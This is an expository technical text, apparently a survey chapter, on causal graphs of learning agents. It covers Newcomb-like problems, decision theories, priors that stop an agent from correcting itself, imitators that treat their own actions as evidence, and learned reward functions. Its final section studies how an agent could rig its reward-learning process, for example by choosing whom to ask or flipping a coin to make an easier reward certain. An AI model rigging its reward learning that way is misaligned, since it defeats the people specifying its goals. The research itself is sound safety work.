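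The learner may never converge, so the theorem does not imply that it will converge to two-boxing. Suppose a learner rates each option by its average payoff so far, explores less and less often, and starts by one-boxing. The closed box is then nearly always full, so one-boxing pays about 10 and each exploratory two-boxing pays about 11. When the average for two-boxing passes 10, the learner switches. The predictor then leaves the box empty, and a single payoff of about 1 brings the average back below 10, so the learner returns to one-boxing. Offsetting each payoff of 1 takes about nine exploratory payoffs of 11. As exploration becomes rarer, the learner can one-box in almost every round without its policy ever settling.

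This behaviour fits another of their theorems, about learners in single-state problems whose policies are nearly deterministic at each moment. If such a learner's action frequencies converge, every action with a positive long-run frequency must be worth the same when the learner always takes it. Always one-boxing is worth 10 and always two-boxing is worth 1, so the learner's frequencies cannot converge to a mix of the two.

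A strongly ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the environment's response. But a learner may be unable to reach it, as in the Death in Damascus problem. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller does. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability y, the expected value is 20y(1 − y), which is highest at y = 1/2, the only ratifiable policy. A common type of learner, ε-greedy, takes its highest-rated action except for a small probability of exploring, so it never divides its choices evenly and cannot converge here.

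Softmax learners, whose action probabilities vary smoothly with their estimates, can do better. In a version of the problem where dying in Aleppo is still worth 5, the best policy is ratifiable and goes there with probability 2/3. Simulated softmax learners reliably found this policy if they became decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, and the rewards push a softmax learner away from it. They prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

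Learners that stop exploring need only reach a *weakly* ratifiable policy, in which all the actions they take are equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing. A learner could therefore keep one-boxing, and do well, because it no longer tries taking both boxes.

These theorems cover value-based learners that don't build a model of the environment. Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly, for future work. Adjusting x directly doesn't solve the problem by itself. The usual policy-gradient estimate weights each action by its return and assumes the environment's response doesn't depend on π. In the box example, the estimate's expected value is −1 per unit of x, but the true slope is 9, so the agent moves towards two-boxing.

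One remedy is to learn a function that predicts the value of a whole policy, but Bell and colleagues say it is not yet clear how practical this is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also cites their results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It implements agents for small problems, including Newcomblike ones. These agents plan using the lowest expected value over a set of possible models instead of relying on a single model.

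### Decision theories as choices of intervention

The disagreement between the two graphs corresponds to an older dispute about rational choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the main positions by the variable each one sets. In its graphs, each variable has an extra parent, called its mechanism variable, that represents the variable's rule. For a decision D, the mechanism variable is the agent's policy, π. In Newcomb's problem, π affects both the decision and, through the prediction's own mechanism, the prediction.

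*Causal decision theory* chooses the action with the best effects. It compares values of

E[U | do(D = d), observations].

The intervention removes the arrow from π to D, so the action carries no information about the prediction, and the agent two-boxes. *Functional decision theory* compares values of

E[U | do(π = p)],

where p is a candidate policy. This leaves the arrows from π in place, so both the action and the prediction change, and the agent one-boxes. (Evidential decision theory conditions on the action instead of intervening, so that the agent treats its own action as evidence.)

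The two expressions also differ in whether they take account of what the agent has observed. Suppose the closed box is transparent, and the predictor fills it with probability y, where y is the agent's probability of one-boxing *if it sees a full box*. An agent that sees an empty box takes both and gets 1. Before looking, the value of the policy is

y · [10y + 11(1 − y)] + (1 − y) · 1 = 1 + 10y − y²,

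which is highest at y = 1. After the agent sees a full box, the expected value is 11 − y, which is highest at y = 0. Switching from actions to policies therefore changes nothing if the agent also takes its observation into account. MacDermott and colleagues use the term *updateless* for theories that choose the policy without conditioning on observations.

A policy node also prevents a contradiction in problems like this one. If the prediction depended on the action, and the action on the prediction the agent saw, the graph would contain a cycle. An agent that one-boxes only when the box is empty would make any such prediction wrong. With a policy node, the arrows instead run from the policy to the prediction and from both to the action. The predictor can then correctly forecast how the agent will respond to a full box.

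The modeller must also decide what an intervention on the policy changes. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents with identical source code each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If setting π changes only the program running in one machine, the twin is unaffected and the agent should defect. If it changes what the shared source code does wherever it runs, the twin changes too and the agent should cooperate. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) makes the same distinction between intervening on a physical fact about how the agent's body behaves and on a logical fact about its decision function.

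The table gives the recommendations of the four theories in MacDermott and colleagues' classification that use interventions.

| Theory | What the agent sets | Kind of causation | Closed box | Transparent box, seen full | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | action, given observations | physical | take both | take both | defect |
| Updateless causal | policy | physical | take one | take one | defect |
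| Updateful functional | action, given observations | logical | take one | take both | cooperate |
| Functional | policy | logical | take one | take one | cooperate |

The theories also need different evidence. To measure the effects of actions, a researcher can randomly assign actions to similar agents, provided that the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. In the box example, the two-boxing group would earn 1 more. To measure the effects of policies, the researcher can randomly assign policies before the predictor inspects the agents, and the one-boxing group would earn 9 more. Both experiments are sound, but they measure different effects. MacDermott and colleagues know of no way, even in principle, to find the effects of logical interventions by observation or experiment, which they consider a serious weakness of functional decision theory.

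### The case for actions and the case for policies

By the time the agent acts, the box is already full or empty. The agent can't change this, and taking both boxes gains 1 either way, so causal decision theorists conclude that it should take both. MacDermott and colleagues consider this the theory's greatest appeal, since it seems bizarre to choose an action for any reason other than its effects.

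Defenders of policy choice reply that agents who reason this way end up with less. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) makes this objection to causal decision theory, which prescribes low-scoring actions in problems where high scores are possible. A causal decision theorist can answer that the comparison is unfair, because the two-boxer faced an empty box and got 1 by taking both boxes, but would have got 0 by taking only the empty one. On this view, the predictor rewards agents for being disposed to take one box, and that disposition can raise an agent's score even if taking one box is unwise.

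If an agent's reward depends on its disposition, the obvious response is to choose the disposition. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal decision theorist would do this if it could. In their transparent version of the problem, one box holds $1,000, the large box may hold $1,000,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent that always takes both boxes expects to win $11,000. If it could commit in advance to taking only the large box when that box is full, it would expect $990,010, so it would make the commitment. An agent that acts the way it would have wished to commit to acting gets the same result without needing a chance to commit.

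A card game in *Embedded Agency* supports the case for choosing policies and requires only an intelligent opponent. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may reveal it. Bob then states his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. If she draws a low card, revealing it costs her nothing, while hiding it from an uncertain Bob costs her 25 cents. If she considers only the present action, she should reveal it. But if she always reveals low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card. Her average loss is then 50 cents, compared with 25 cents if she always hides her card.

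The causal decision theorist can accept both examples. A commitment made before the prediction causes the box to be full, so causal decision theory recommends making it. But the theory denies that an agent that made no commitment can bring about the same result later. *Embedded Agency* also raises the practical difficulty that choosing a policy in advance makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation it may face, while a realistic agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along.

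A causal graph resolves much of this dispute because it requires the modeller to specify who chooses and when. A designer who writes the program before the predictor reads it can set x, and for that designer the value is 1 + 9x. Someone who can only override one action of a finished agent, without the predictor's knowledge, cannot change what is in the box and should take both boxes. The case is harder when the agent's present reasoning is the same computation that the predictor has already run. Whether that agent can still choose x depends on whether the modeller accepts logical causation, and the experiments described above cannot settle that.

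Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, compares decision theories from the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to adopt one of them, and judges each by the average utility that would result. Sjölander proves that causal decision theory does at least as well as any other theory that gives everyone the same action, if the agents' beliefs are correct and the decision theory affects utility only through the action. The second condition corresponds to the assumption that made action nodes and policy nodes agree in the greenhouse example.

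Newcomb's problem can violate the condition, and Sjölander calculates by how much. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when the population switches from a one-boxing theory to causal decision theory. With the amounts used here, the switch gains 1 from the second box and loses 10Δ from the closed one, so it increases the total payoff only if Δ is below 0.1. A predictor that relies on age and education may not react to the switch, in which case Δ is 0 and two-boxing yields 1 more. A predictor that can read signs of the agent's reasoning, such as eye movements or neural activity, may have a Δ close to 1, in which case one-boxing yields nearly 9 more.

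The best policy may also be random. Suppose the predictor watches two independent trial runs and leaves the closed box empty only if the agent takes both boxes in both runs. An agent that two-boxes with probability t faces an empty box with probability t², so its expected value is t + 10(1 − t²). This reaches its maximum of 10.025 at t = 0.05, slightly more than the 10 from always one-boxing. Sjölander's general condition for a random policy to be best is that the slope of the predictor's response equals the ratio of the small prize to the large one. In the original example the slope is 1, well above the ratio of 0.1, so always one-boxing is best.

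### Agents that predict their own policy

In all these graphs, the policy is outside the environment even when the environment responds to it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) includes both in a single model. Its agent considers many possible "universes", each of which gives probabilities for the agent's next action, observation and reward. The agent learns from its history which universe it is probably in, and so learns about its own behaviour and its surroundings at the same time.

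To choose its actions rather than only forecast them, the agent keeps its predictions of what follows each action but replaces its predictions of the actions themselves with a policy π, which it then optimises. The policy is a free choice in the planning step and an uncertain quantity in the learning step. This requires the agent to give every action a positive probability after every history, because the probability of an observation given a zero-probability action is undefined, as Hájek pointed out. Including one universe in which everything is random is enough to meet this requirement.

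This agent evaluates actions by conditional probabilities. Although π appears in the optimisation, the agent does not intervene on a policy node, as it would under functional decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues prefer conditional probabilities to causal interventions partly because they allow similar agents to cooperate in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, and partly because current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. They set functional decision theory aside because it is hard to formalise for sequences of decisions and is not closely related to foundation models.

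They also compare their agent with two related designs. Self-AIXI (Catt et al., 2023) predicts its own future behaviour but keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, so its actions give it no evidence about the environment beyond their results. Joint AIXI (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses a single model for both its policy and the environment. But in the standard version of that model, the agent's own behaviour is too complex to be included among the hypotheses, so the agent may never learn to predict itself.

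Meulemans and colleagues construct a class of hypotheses that includes such agents. They prove that when several of these agents interact, each one's policy comes close to the best response to its beliefs about the universe, including itself. The proof concerns idealised agents, and the best response to an agent's beliefs can still be a poor policy if those beliefs are wrong about actions the agent rarely takes.

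## Placing the environment and the prior over environments

In most graphs of a learning agent, nobody chooses the environment μ. Physics determines how fast the greenhouse bed dries out, and the rate may be unknown to both the grower and the controller. If an analyst fixes μ at its true value and the agent knows that value, the graph describes an agent that has nothing left to learn. Like the unknown state of the soil, an unknown μ needs a probability distribution, so the graph must include a node for μ.

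### A hidden node for the environment

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) add such a node, μ, whose values are complete environments. Arrows run from μ to every observation and, in graphs that show the state of the world, to every state. Like Θ, the earlier hidden node for a single unknown rule, μ has no arrow to any action.

Everitt and Hutter introduce the idea with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake may set it off, but the modeller doesn't know how it responds to either, and so adds a hidden node for the rule that governs its response, with an arrow to the alarm. The burglar's arrow goes to the alarm and not to the rule, since a burglar can trigger an alarm without changing how it works. In the same way, an action's arrow goes to the next observation and not to μ. If pulling a slot machine's lever wears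 the machine out, the wear is part of the world's state, and μ includes the rule for how it builds up.

The prior ξ gives each candidate environment a probability ξ(μ). Let μ(h) be the probability that μ produces the observations in a history h, given the actions in it:

μ(h) = ∏ μ(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, aᵢ).

Averaging this over all the candidates gives the mixture:

ξ(h) = Σ ξ(μ) · μ(h).

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate after the history h:

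ξ(μ | h) = ξ(μ) · μ(h) / ξ(h).

To predict the next observation, the agent weights each candidate's prediction by its posterior:

ξ(o | h, a) = Σ ξ(μ | h) · μ(o | h, a).

The policy cancels out of these formulas, because the agent acts without seeing μ.

Suppose a gambling machine pays out with probability 0.8 on every pull or 0.2 on every pull, and the two versions are equally likely. The predicted chance of a first payout is 0.5. After one payout, the better version has a posterior probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the predicted chance of another payout is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the second pull fails, the prediction returns to 0.5.

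ξ(o | h, a) gives a probability for every observation after every history and action, so ξ is by definition a single environment, in which the arm becomes more likely to pay after it has paid. An agent can use ξ for planning as well as prediction. Everitt and Hutter define the value of a policy as its expected utility under ξ, given do(π). This equals the prior-weighted average of the policy's values in the candidate environments, so the best policy for ξ is also the best response to uncertainty about the environment.

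The replacement fails for interventions on the observations. Suppose a technician forces the machine to pay on the first pull. This payout is no evidence about the arm, so the chance of a second one is still 0.5. A graph that replaces μ with an arrow from the first payout to the second would wrongly give 0.68. Everitt and Hutter describe the same problem in the alarm example. When the alarm rings, the security company and a neighbour both call. If the modeller removes the alarm from the graph, the two calls are still correlated, but an arrow between them would be wrong because neither causes the other.

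### What dashed arrows leave out

Drawing μ with arrows to almost every node makes a graph hard to read, so Everitt and Hutter often leave it out and use a dashed arrow wherever the agent doesn't know the causal relationship. A dashed arrow into a node means the omitted μ also points to that node. Starting states have no incoming arrows in the drawing, but the omitted μ points to them too.

This shorthand makes it easy to overlook a connection. With two pulls of the arm, the short graph has a dashed arrow from each pull to its own payout and nothing between the payouts, so applying d-separation to it implies that the payouts are independent. In the full graph, they are connected through their shared parent μ. Everitt and Hutter give the same warning about Markov decision processes, where successive rewards are independent given the state between them only if μ is fixed or observed.

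The mistake can change the recommended behaviour. Suppose the agent has two pulls and can also use a second machine, known to pay with probability 0.55. Using the known machine twice has an expected value of 1.1. If the agent tries the unknown machine first, that pull has an expected value of 0.5. If it pays, the agent pulls it again for an expected 0.68, and if it fails, the agent switches to the known machine for 0.55. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.115, so the agent should try the unknown machine first.

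The unknown arm can be worth pulling, and remembering the first result can be useful, because that result is evidence about the arm's later payouts. Treating the payouts as independent replaces the unknown arm with one that pays with probability 0.5 on every pull. That arm is never worth pulling, and the agent appears to have no use for a memory of the first result. An analysis that leaves out μ therefore misses most of what a learning agent does to gain information.

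### Whose prior it is

Adding a hidden node for μ partly answers Richard Kennaway's objection that the agent does not know σ or p, because the true rules no longer have to be known, though someone still has to supply a list of candidate rules and a probability for each.

For the Mars rover, the designer supplies both. Before the landing, engineers know something about Martian wind, such as how quickly it is likely to change. royf would build this knowledge into p and treat the actual wind speed as part of the hidden state. The designer could in principle include every possible law of physics among the candidates, but royf points out that a larger space of beliefs makes learning harder.

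The true environment may also be missing from the list, and Everitt and Hutter usually don't require its inclusion. Suppose the arm pays half the time, but the agent considers only payout probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Every payout multiplies the odds of the 0.8 version by four, and every failure divides them by four, so the agent's belief swings between the two versions indefinitely.

Different priors can lead to opposite conclusions from the same observations. A commenter under royf's post imagines drawing three red jellybeans in a row from a bowl. If the bowl started with ten red and ten white beans, the chance that the next one is red falls to 7/17. If a monkey filled it by throwing in red and white beans with equal probability, the chance stays at 1/2. If the proportion of red beans is unknown, the chance rises to 4/5. The commenter concluded that a bad prior can make an agent learn in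 the wrong direction. royf replied that only one belief is correct for a given prior and set of observations, and that a critic who calls this belief wrong is just relying on different information.

The two positions are compatible if the graph specifies whose prior ξ is. royf describes how an agent should update its own belief, while the commenter describes how that update looks to someone who knows how the bowl was filled, as a designer might.

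If the designer chooses the policy π directly, the prior ξ can represent the designer's knowledge, and the agent need not have beliefs. If the graph describes a Bayesian agent that chooses its own policy, ξ is the belief the agent has before it acts, and the agent cannot choose it. If the designer also decides what the agent will believe at the start, ξ is one of the designer's free choices.

If ξ is treated as a free choice, it should be scored by the reward the designer expects, which can differ from the reward the agent expects. Suppose the agent has one pull and can use either the unknown arm or the machine that pays with probability 0.55. If the agent's prior for the better version of the arm is x, it expects 0.2 + 0.6x from the arm and will choose it if x is above about 0.58. The designer has reason to think the better version has probability 0.7, and so expects 0.62 for any x above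 that threshold. Setting x = 1 makes the agent expect 0.8, but the designer should still expect 0.62.

An analyst who varied ξ and scored each choice by the agent's own expectations would always pick the most optimistic prior. The designer has to score each prior by separate information about the world. With repeated pulls, x = 1 is harmful because no number of failures can lower a probability of 1, so if the arm is the worse one, the agent will keep pulling it forever.

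In practice, few systems have a prior that somebody wrote down. Everitt and Hutter suggest that a neural network's tendency to favour some configurations over others loosely corresponds to ξ, but they warn that results about perfect Bayesian agents may not apply to real ones. Engineers can influence this tendency, for example by choosing the network's architecture, but they cannot set it exactly. Besides shaping an agent's beliefs about facts, the prior helps determine whether the agent can rig the process by which it learns its reward function.

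### Priors that prevent their own correction

More data may not correct an agent's poor prior, because the agent's beliefs affect which data it collects. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study this problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and follows the best policy for their mixture ξ. One standard prior for AIXI favours environments that short programs can generate. Program length depends on the programming language, or more formally on the universal Turing machine, which someone has to choose.

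The choice of language matters little for pure prediction. When a Bayesian predictor of this type forecasts a computable sequence of bits, changing the language changes the bound on its errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee, because it may never try the actions that its prior is wrong about.

Their central example is the *dogmatic prior*. It gives high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some policy π but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from π. Suppose arm A pays 0.2 per pull on average and arm B pays 0.9. The agent's prior gives 90% to a trap, in which pulling B ends all rewards, and 10% to the true environment. An agent that maximizes long-run average reward expects 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 from switching to B and 0.2 from staying with A, so it stays.

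Pulling A has the same results whether or not B is a trap, so after a million pulls of A the agent still assigns a 90% probability to the trap. A single payout from B would disprove the trap, but the agent has no reason to pull B. It updates its beliefs correctly and always chooses the best action according to them.

The general proof works the same way for any computable policy π, with rewards between 0 and 1. It gives the trap a prior weight of 1/2 and an ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. The two make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so the trap's posterior stays at 1/(1 + ε) and departing from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.1, these values are about 0.91 and 0.09. The agent will stick to π as long as the expected value of following it under the ordinary mixture is greater than ε.

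The policy π can be very bad. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets a third of the bits right, when random guessing would get half. In a bandit problem with several arms, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any one arm, as long as that arm's expected reward is nonzero.

Leike and Hutter's proof relies on the mixture ξ being one of the environments the agent considers. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that don't contain their own mixture. In that version, every environment in the class is paired with another that behaves identically while the agent follows π but punishes any deviation, and the prior gives the second much more weight than the first.

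A different construction, the *indifference prior*, makes every policy look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. The prior covers environments that combine the agent's actions with a secret random key before responding. Since every key is equally likely, the agent expects the same observations whatever it does, and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

Leike and Hutter prove that, for any computable policy π and any margin, there is a prior ξ that makes AIXI perform within that margin of π in every environment. A designer who can choose any prior can therefore get nearly the same performance as by choosing π directly, even if the graph marks the policy as the agent's choice. An analyst who leaves ξ unspecified can say very little about what a Bayesian agent will do.

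The problem has limits. AIXI learns to predict the value of the policy it follows. In ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can always get back to every state, a Bayesian agent that looks ever further ahead eventually acts optimally. Leike and Hutter also regard the priors in their proofs as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior.

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Meulemans and colleagues note that Thompson sampling helps. In this method, the agent draws an environment from its posterior and acts as if that environment were the true one. In the example with two arms, a tenth of these draws select the environment in which B yields 0.9, so the agent soon tries B and discovers its mistake.

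But if B were a trap, the agent would lose all its future rewards by running that experiment. Until it pulls B, an agent with a false fear has the same evidence as one with a justified fear. Leike and Hutter raise a related concern about BayesExp, an algorithm that explores enough to become nearly optimal on average over time. It has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The designer must decide whether to accept this risk, since the agent has already rejected the experiment based on its own calculation under ξ.

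### An agent's own actions as evidence

The agent's actions have not counted as evidence about μ so far, because the graph has no arrow from μ to an action. An expert who knows the environment can choose actions based on μ, so a graph of the expert has that arrow and the expert's actions are evidence about μ. Suppose an expert goes left with probability 0.9 in environment 1 and 0.1 in environment 2, and the two environments are equally likely. An observer who sees the expert go left should raise the probability of environment 1 from 0.5 to 0.9.

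Suppose an agent that cannot see the environment imitates the expert. Its model predicts "left" with probability 0.5, so it picks a direction at random and happens to go left. If it updates on this action as it would on the expert's, its belief in environment 1 also rises to 0.9, although it has learned nothing. If it instead treats the action as an intervention, the arrow from μ to the action disappears and its belief stays at 0.5.

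Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this mistake a self-delusion. They compare the two posteriors after an action a and an observation o. In the notation used here, conditioning on the action gives

P(μ | a, o) ∝ ξ(μ) · P(a | μ) · μ(o | a),

while intervening gives

P(μ | do(a), o) ∝ ξ(μ) · μ(o | a).

The only difference is P(a | μ), the probability that the expert would take this action in environment μ. An agent that generated the action itself should leave this factor out, because it can learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

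The extra factor can outweigh real evidence. Suppose going left is rewarded with probability 0.75 in environment 1 and 0.25 in environment 2, and the imitator goes left and gets no reward. Its belief in environment 1 falls to 0.25 if it treats its action as an intervention, but is 0.75 if it counts the action as evidence, even though the outcome pointed to environment 2.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the mistake with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learned from this expert, but can't observe where the prize is, opens a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, when the correct probability is 1/2. They stress that the right calculation depends on the causal order. If the action came first and determined where the prize was, the model's certainty would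 be justified.

They also simulate an imitator choosing among five arms. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. When the imitator treated its past actions as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of three runs of twenty pulls. When it treated them as interventions, it came to favour the best arm in all three runs.

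The first method gets stuck because a failed pull doubles the odds in favour of the arm that just failed. Choosing an arm multiplies its odds of being the best, compared with any particular rival, by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while failing to get a payout divides those odds by 3. The simulations are only an illustration, with three runs per method. Some of the printed runs repeat one arm 15 times or more, which is surprising because a faithful imitator would choose even an arm it was certain about only 60% of the time.

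In ordinary reinforcement learning the problem doesn't normally arise. As Ortega and colleagues explain, the agent's model predicts what follows each action but does not treat the action as a random variable, so the factor P(a | μ) never appears. It arises when a single model both predicts and generates actions, as a language model does with words. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that lacks the information to identify who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The people who wrote its training text usually knew the authors they named, so the model treats its own output as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeats the claim.

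If the expert is available during training, Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching method can correct the problem. The imitator predicts the expert's next action, then takes its own. The expert, who knows the environment, reveals what they would have done, and the imitator is rewarded for having given that action a high probability. Since the imitator's own random choices are no longer linked to the hidden environment during training, it learns not to treat them as evidence.

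Douglas and colleagues show that a model can also learn from the results of its own actions, so it doesn't always need an expert. In their example, a stock trader with private information buys before prices rise and sells before they fall, so every recorded trade makes a profit. A model trained on these records without the private information trades at random but expects a profit every time. After retraining on its own trades, half of which lose money, it no longer expects buying or selling to guarantee a profit.

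They also identify a similar mistake in which the unknown quantity is the agent's own policy. In a card game with three rounds, the player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and then picks each card with the probability that a winner would have picked it, given the cards already played. A random player who starts with a diamond wins only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of winners started with a heart. The model therefore starts with a heart with probability 2/3, although it would always win if it started with a diamond, because it would then play two more diamonds.

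Here the model treats its future play as an unknown fact about the kind of player it is, although that play is a choice. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own play leads to an optimal policy in the limit. In the card game, if each round of retraining imitates the wins from the round before, the probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. They report that experiments with small models on simple games agree with their analysis.

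### Learning by acting and learning from records

A hidden cause of somebody else's actions can also mislead an agent about what those actions achieve. The expert goes left with probability 0.9 in environment 1, where going left succeeds with probability 0.75, and with probability 0.1 in environment 2, where it succeeds with probability 0.25. In a log that covers both environments equally, 90% of the expert's moves to the left took place in environment 1, so those moves succeeded with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. But someone who can't tell the environments apart and always goes left would succeed only half the time. If a safe alternative succeeds with probability 0.6, a learner that trusts the log will go left and do worse.

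This is a separate problem from self-delusion. The learner with the log misjudges the effect of going left before taking any action, while the self-deluded imitator misreads an action it has already taken. Both errors arise because the learner overlooks an arrow from μ to the expert's action.

An agent that learns online, from its own actions as it takes them, avoids the first problem. When it tries going left in many new cases, it doesn't know which environment it is in, so it goes left equally often in both and finds that going left is rewarded half the time. μ still affects the reward, but it no longer has an arrow to the action, so it is not a hidden common cause of the action and the reward.

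This is why Schulte and Poupart trust conditional probabilities from an agent's own experience, even when the agent explores by acting at random. Records of other people's behaviour can be just as reliable if the learner sees what those people saw. In Go, for example, every player sees the whole board, so a program can learn reliably from the games of human masters.

Their example of a failure is a self-driving car that learns from drone footage. The drivers in the footage brake partly because they see the brake lights of the car in front, but the footage doesn't show these lights. The lights are therefore a hidden common cause of the decision to brake and of whether an accident follows.

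The error can be large. In Schulte and Poupart's example of the coach who can't see whether a player is healthy, suppose the policy is to shoot half the time when close to the goal. If the player doesn't shoot, the team keeps the ball near the goal half the time and gets another chance. The policy's probability of scoring is 1/3 when estimated from the conditional probabilities in match records, but 1/6 when calculated using interventions, which account for the fact that only healthy players chose to shoot.

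More records of the same kind won't correct this estimate. Ortega and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about training an imitator only from recordings. Suppose the recorded expert goes left and the imitator goes right. The recording can't show what would have happened next, and a different recording that starts with "right" may come from a different hidden environment. This holds even if the recordings contain every possible sequence of events. Training from recordings alone therefore requires assumptions about the hidden cause, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem how to build these into training.

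Online learning loses its advantage if the agent doesn't retain the observations that led it to act. Suppose the greenhouse controller records when it opened the valve but deletes the moisture readings that prompted it. When it later learns from that record, it is in the same position as the visitor who noticed that open valves go with dry beds.

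## Placing the process that learns the reward function

In the graphs so far, the reward function was fixed before the agent acted. In practice, designers often can't write a reward function that captures what they want, so they start with a simple substitute and revise it when the agent scores well by doing something nobody intended. Many systems instead learn the reward function from people's demonstrations, comparisons or answers to questions. If an agent is still learning its reward function while it tries to maximize reward, it may get more reward by changing what people tell it.

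A modeller who draws a causal graph of an agent that learns its reward function has to decide what that function depends on. Armstrong and colleagues compare making it depend on the history, which the policy helps to produce, with making it depend on the environment, which the policy doesn't affect.

### Two graphs for a learned reward function

Let h be a complete history, meaning every action and observation from the first turn to the last. A reward function R gives each complete history a total score, R(h). In the first graph, R is a node with an arrow from h. The rule for this node is the reward-learning process ρ, where ρ(R | h) is the probability that R is the right reward function to use after history h. The policy π affects the actions in h, and h affects R, so R is a descendant of π.

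In the second graph, the arrow to R comes from the environment μ. η(R | μ) gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, and no directed path leads from π to R. The agent can't see μ, so it still has to estimate R from its history, but R was fixed before the agent acted.

In both graphs the agent chooses π, while ρ or η is fixed. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, the programmer designs both the policy and ρ. If the agent could choose ρ, it would pick a rule that always selects the reward function that is easiest to satisfy, and it would have no reason to learn anything.

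The definition of ρ is broad enough to include any process that assigns a reward function to every history, even if the AI learns nothing about humans from it. In one of the post's examples, an AI has to find out whether humans prefer cake or death. It could write either word on the ground and accept whatever is written there as the answer, and this process would count as a ρ. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define two conditions that a good process should meet.

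### Uninfluenceable and unriggable processes

A process ρ is *uninfluenceable* for a prior ξ if it could have come from the second graph. Formally, there must be some η such that, for every reward function R and every complete history h,

ρ(R | h) = Σ ξ(μ | h) · η(R | μ),

where the sum runs over environments. The agent updates its beliefs about the environment by Bayes' rule, and its beliefs about the reward function follow from them.

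A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change which reward function it should expect, on average, to end up with. Reward functions can be averaged like numbers: a half-and-half mixture of two of them gives each history the average of its two scores. The expected reward function after a complete history h is

e(h) = Σ ρ(R | h) · R.

The process is unriggable for ξ if, starting from any partial history g, the sum

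Σ P(h | g, π, ξ) · e(h)

over complete histories is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a Bayesian agent's future beliefs equal its present ones on average, however it gathers evidence. Averaging over possible histories therefore removes the policy π from the sum.

*Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates the condition with a coin that someone has tossed but the AI has not seen. One reward function applies if the coin shows heads, and another if it shows tails. If the AI looks, it becomes certain of one or the other, each with probability 1/2, and otherwise it stays evenly divided between them. The expected reward function is the same in both cases. But if the AI can turn the coin over to show heads, it can make the first reward function certain, and the process is riggable.

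### One learning rule under three priors

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child asks one parent which career to value and treats the answer as final. Whichever parent answers, the process ρ assigns probability 1 to the banker reward function R_B after the answer "banker" and to the doctor reward function R_D after "doctor". Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so R_B gives a reward of 10 after any history, and R_D gives a reward of 1.

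There are four possible environments. In μ_BD, for instance, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The probability of hearing "banker" is ξ(μ_BB) + ξ(μ_BD) from the mother and ξ(μ_BB) + ξ(μ_DB) from the father. The process is unriggable exactly when these two probabilities are equal, that is, when ξ(μ_BD) = ξ(μ_DB).

Suppose first that the parents always agree, with μ_BB and μ_DD equally likely. The process is then uninfluenceable. The required η makes R_B certain in μ_BB and R_D certain in μ_DD. The child can infer which environment it is in from either parent's answer, so η and Bayes' rule give the probabilities in ρ.

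Now suppose that all four environments are equally likely. The child hears "banker" with probability 1/2 from either parent, so the process is unriggable. But no η can produce it. If the mother says "banker", μ_BB and μ_BD are equally likely and R_B is certain, so η must make R_B certain in both. If the father says "doctor", μ_BD and μ_DD are equally likely and R_D is certain, so η must also make R_D certain in μ_BD. It can't make both certain in μ_BD, so the process is influenceable.

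Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother leads to R_B and a reward of 10, and asking the father leads to R_D and a reward of 1. The child has nothing left to learn and chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask.

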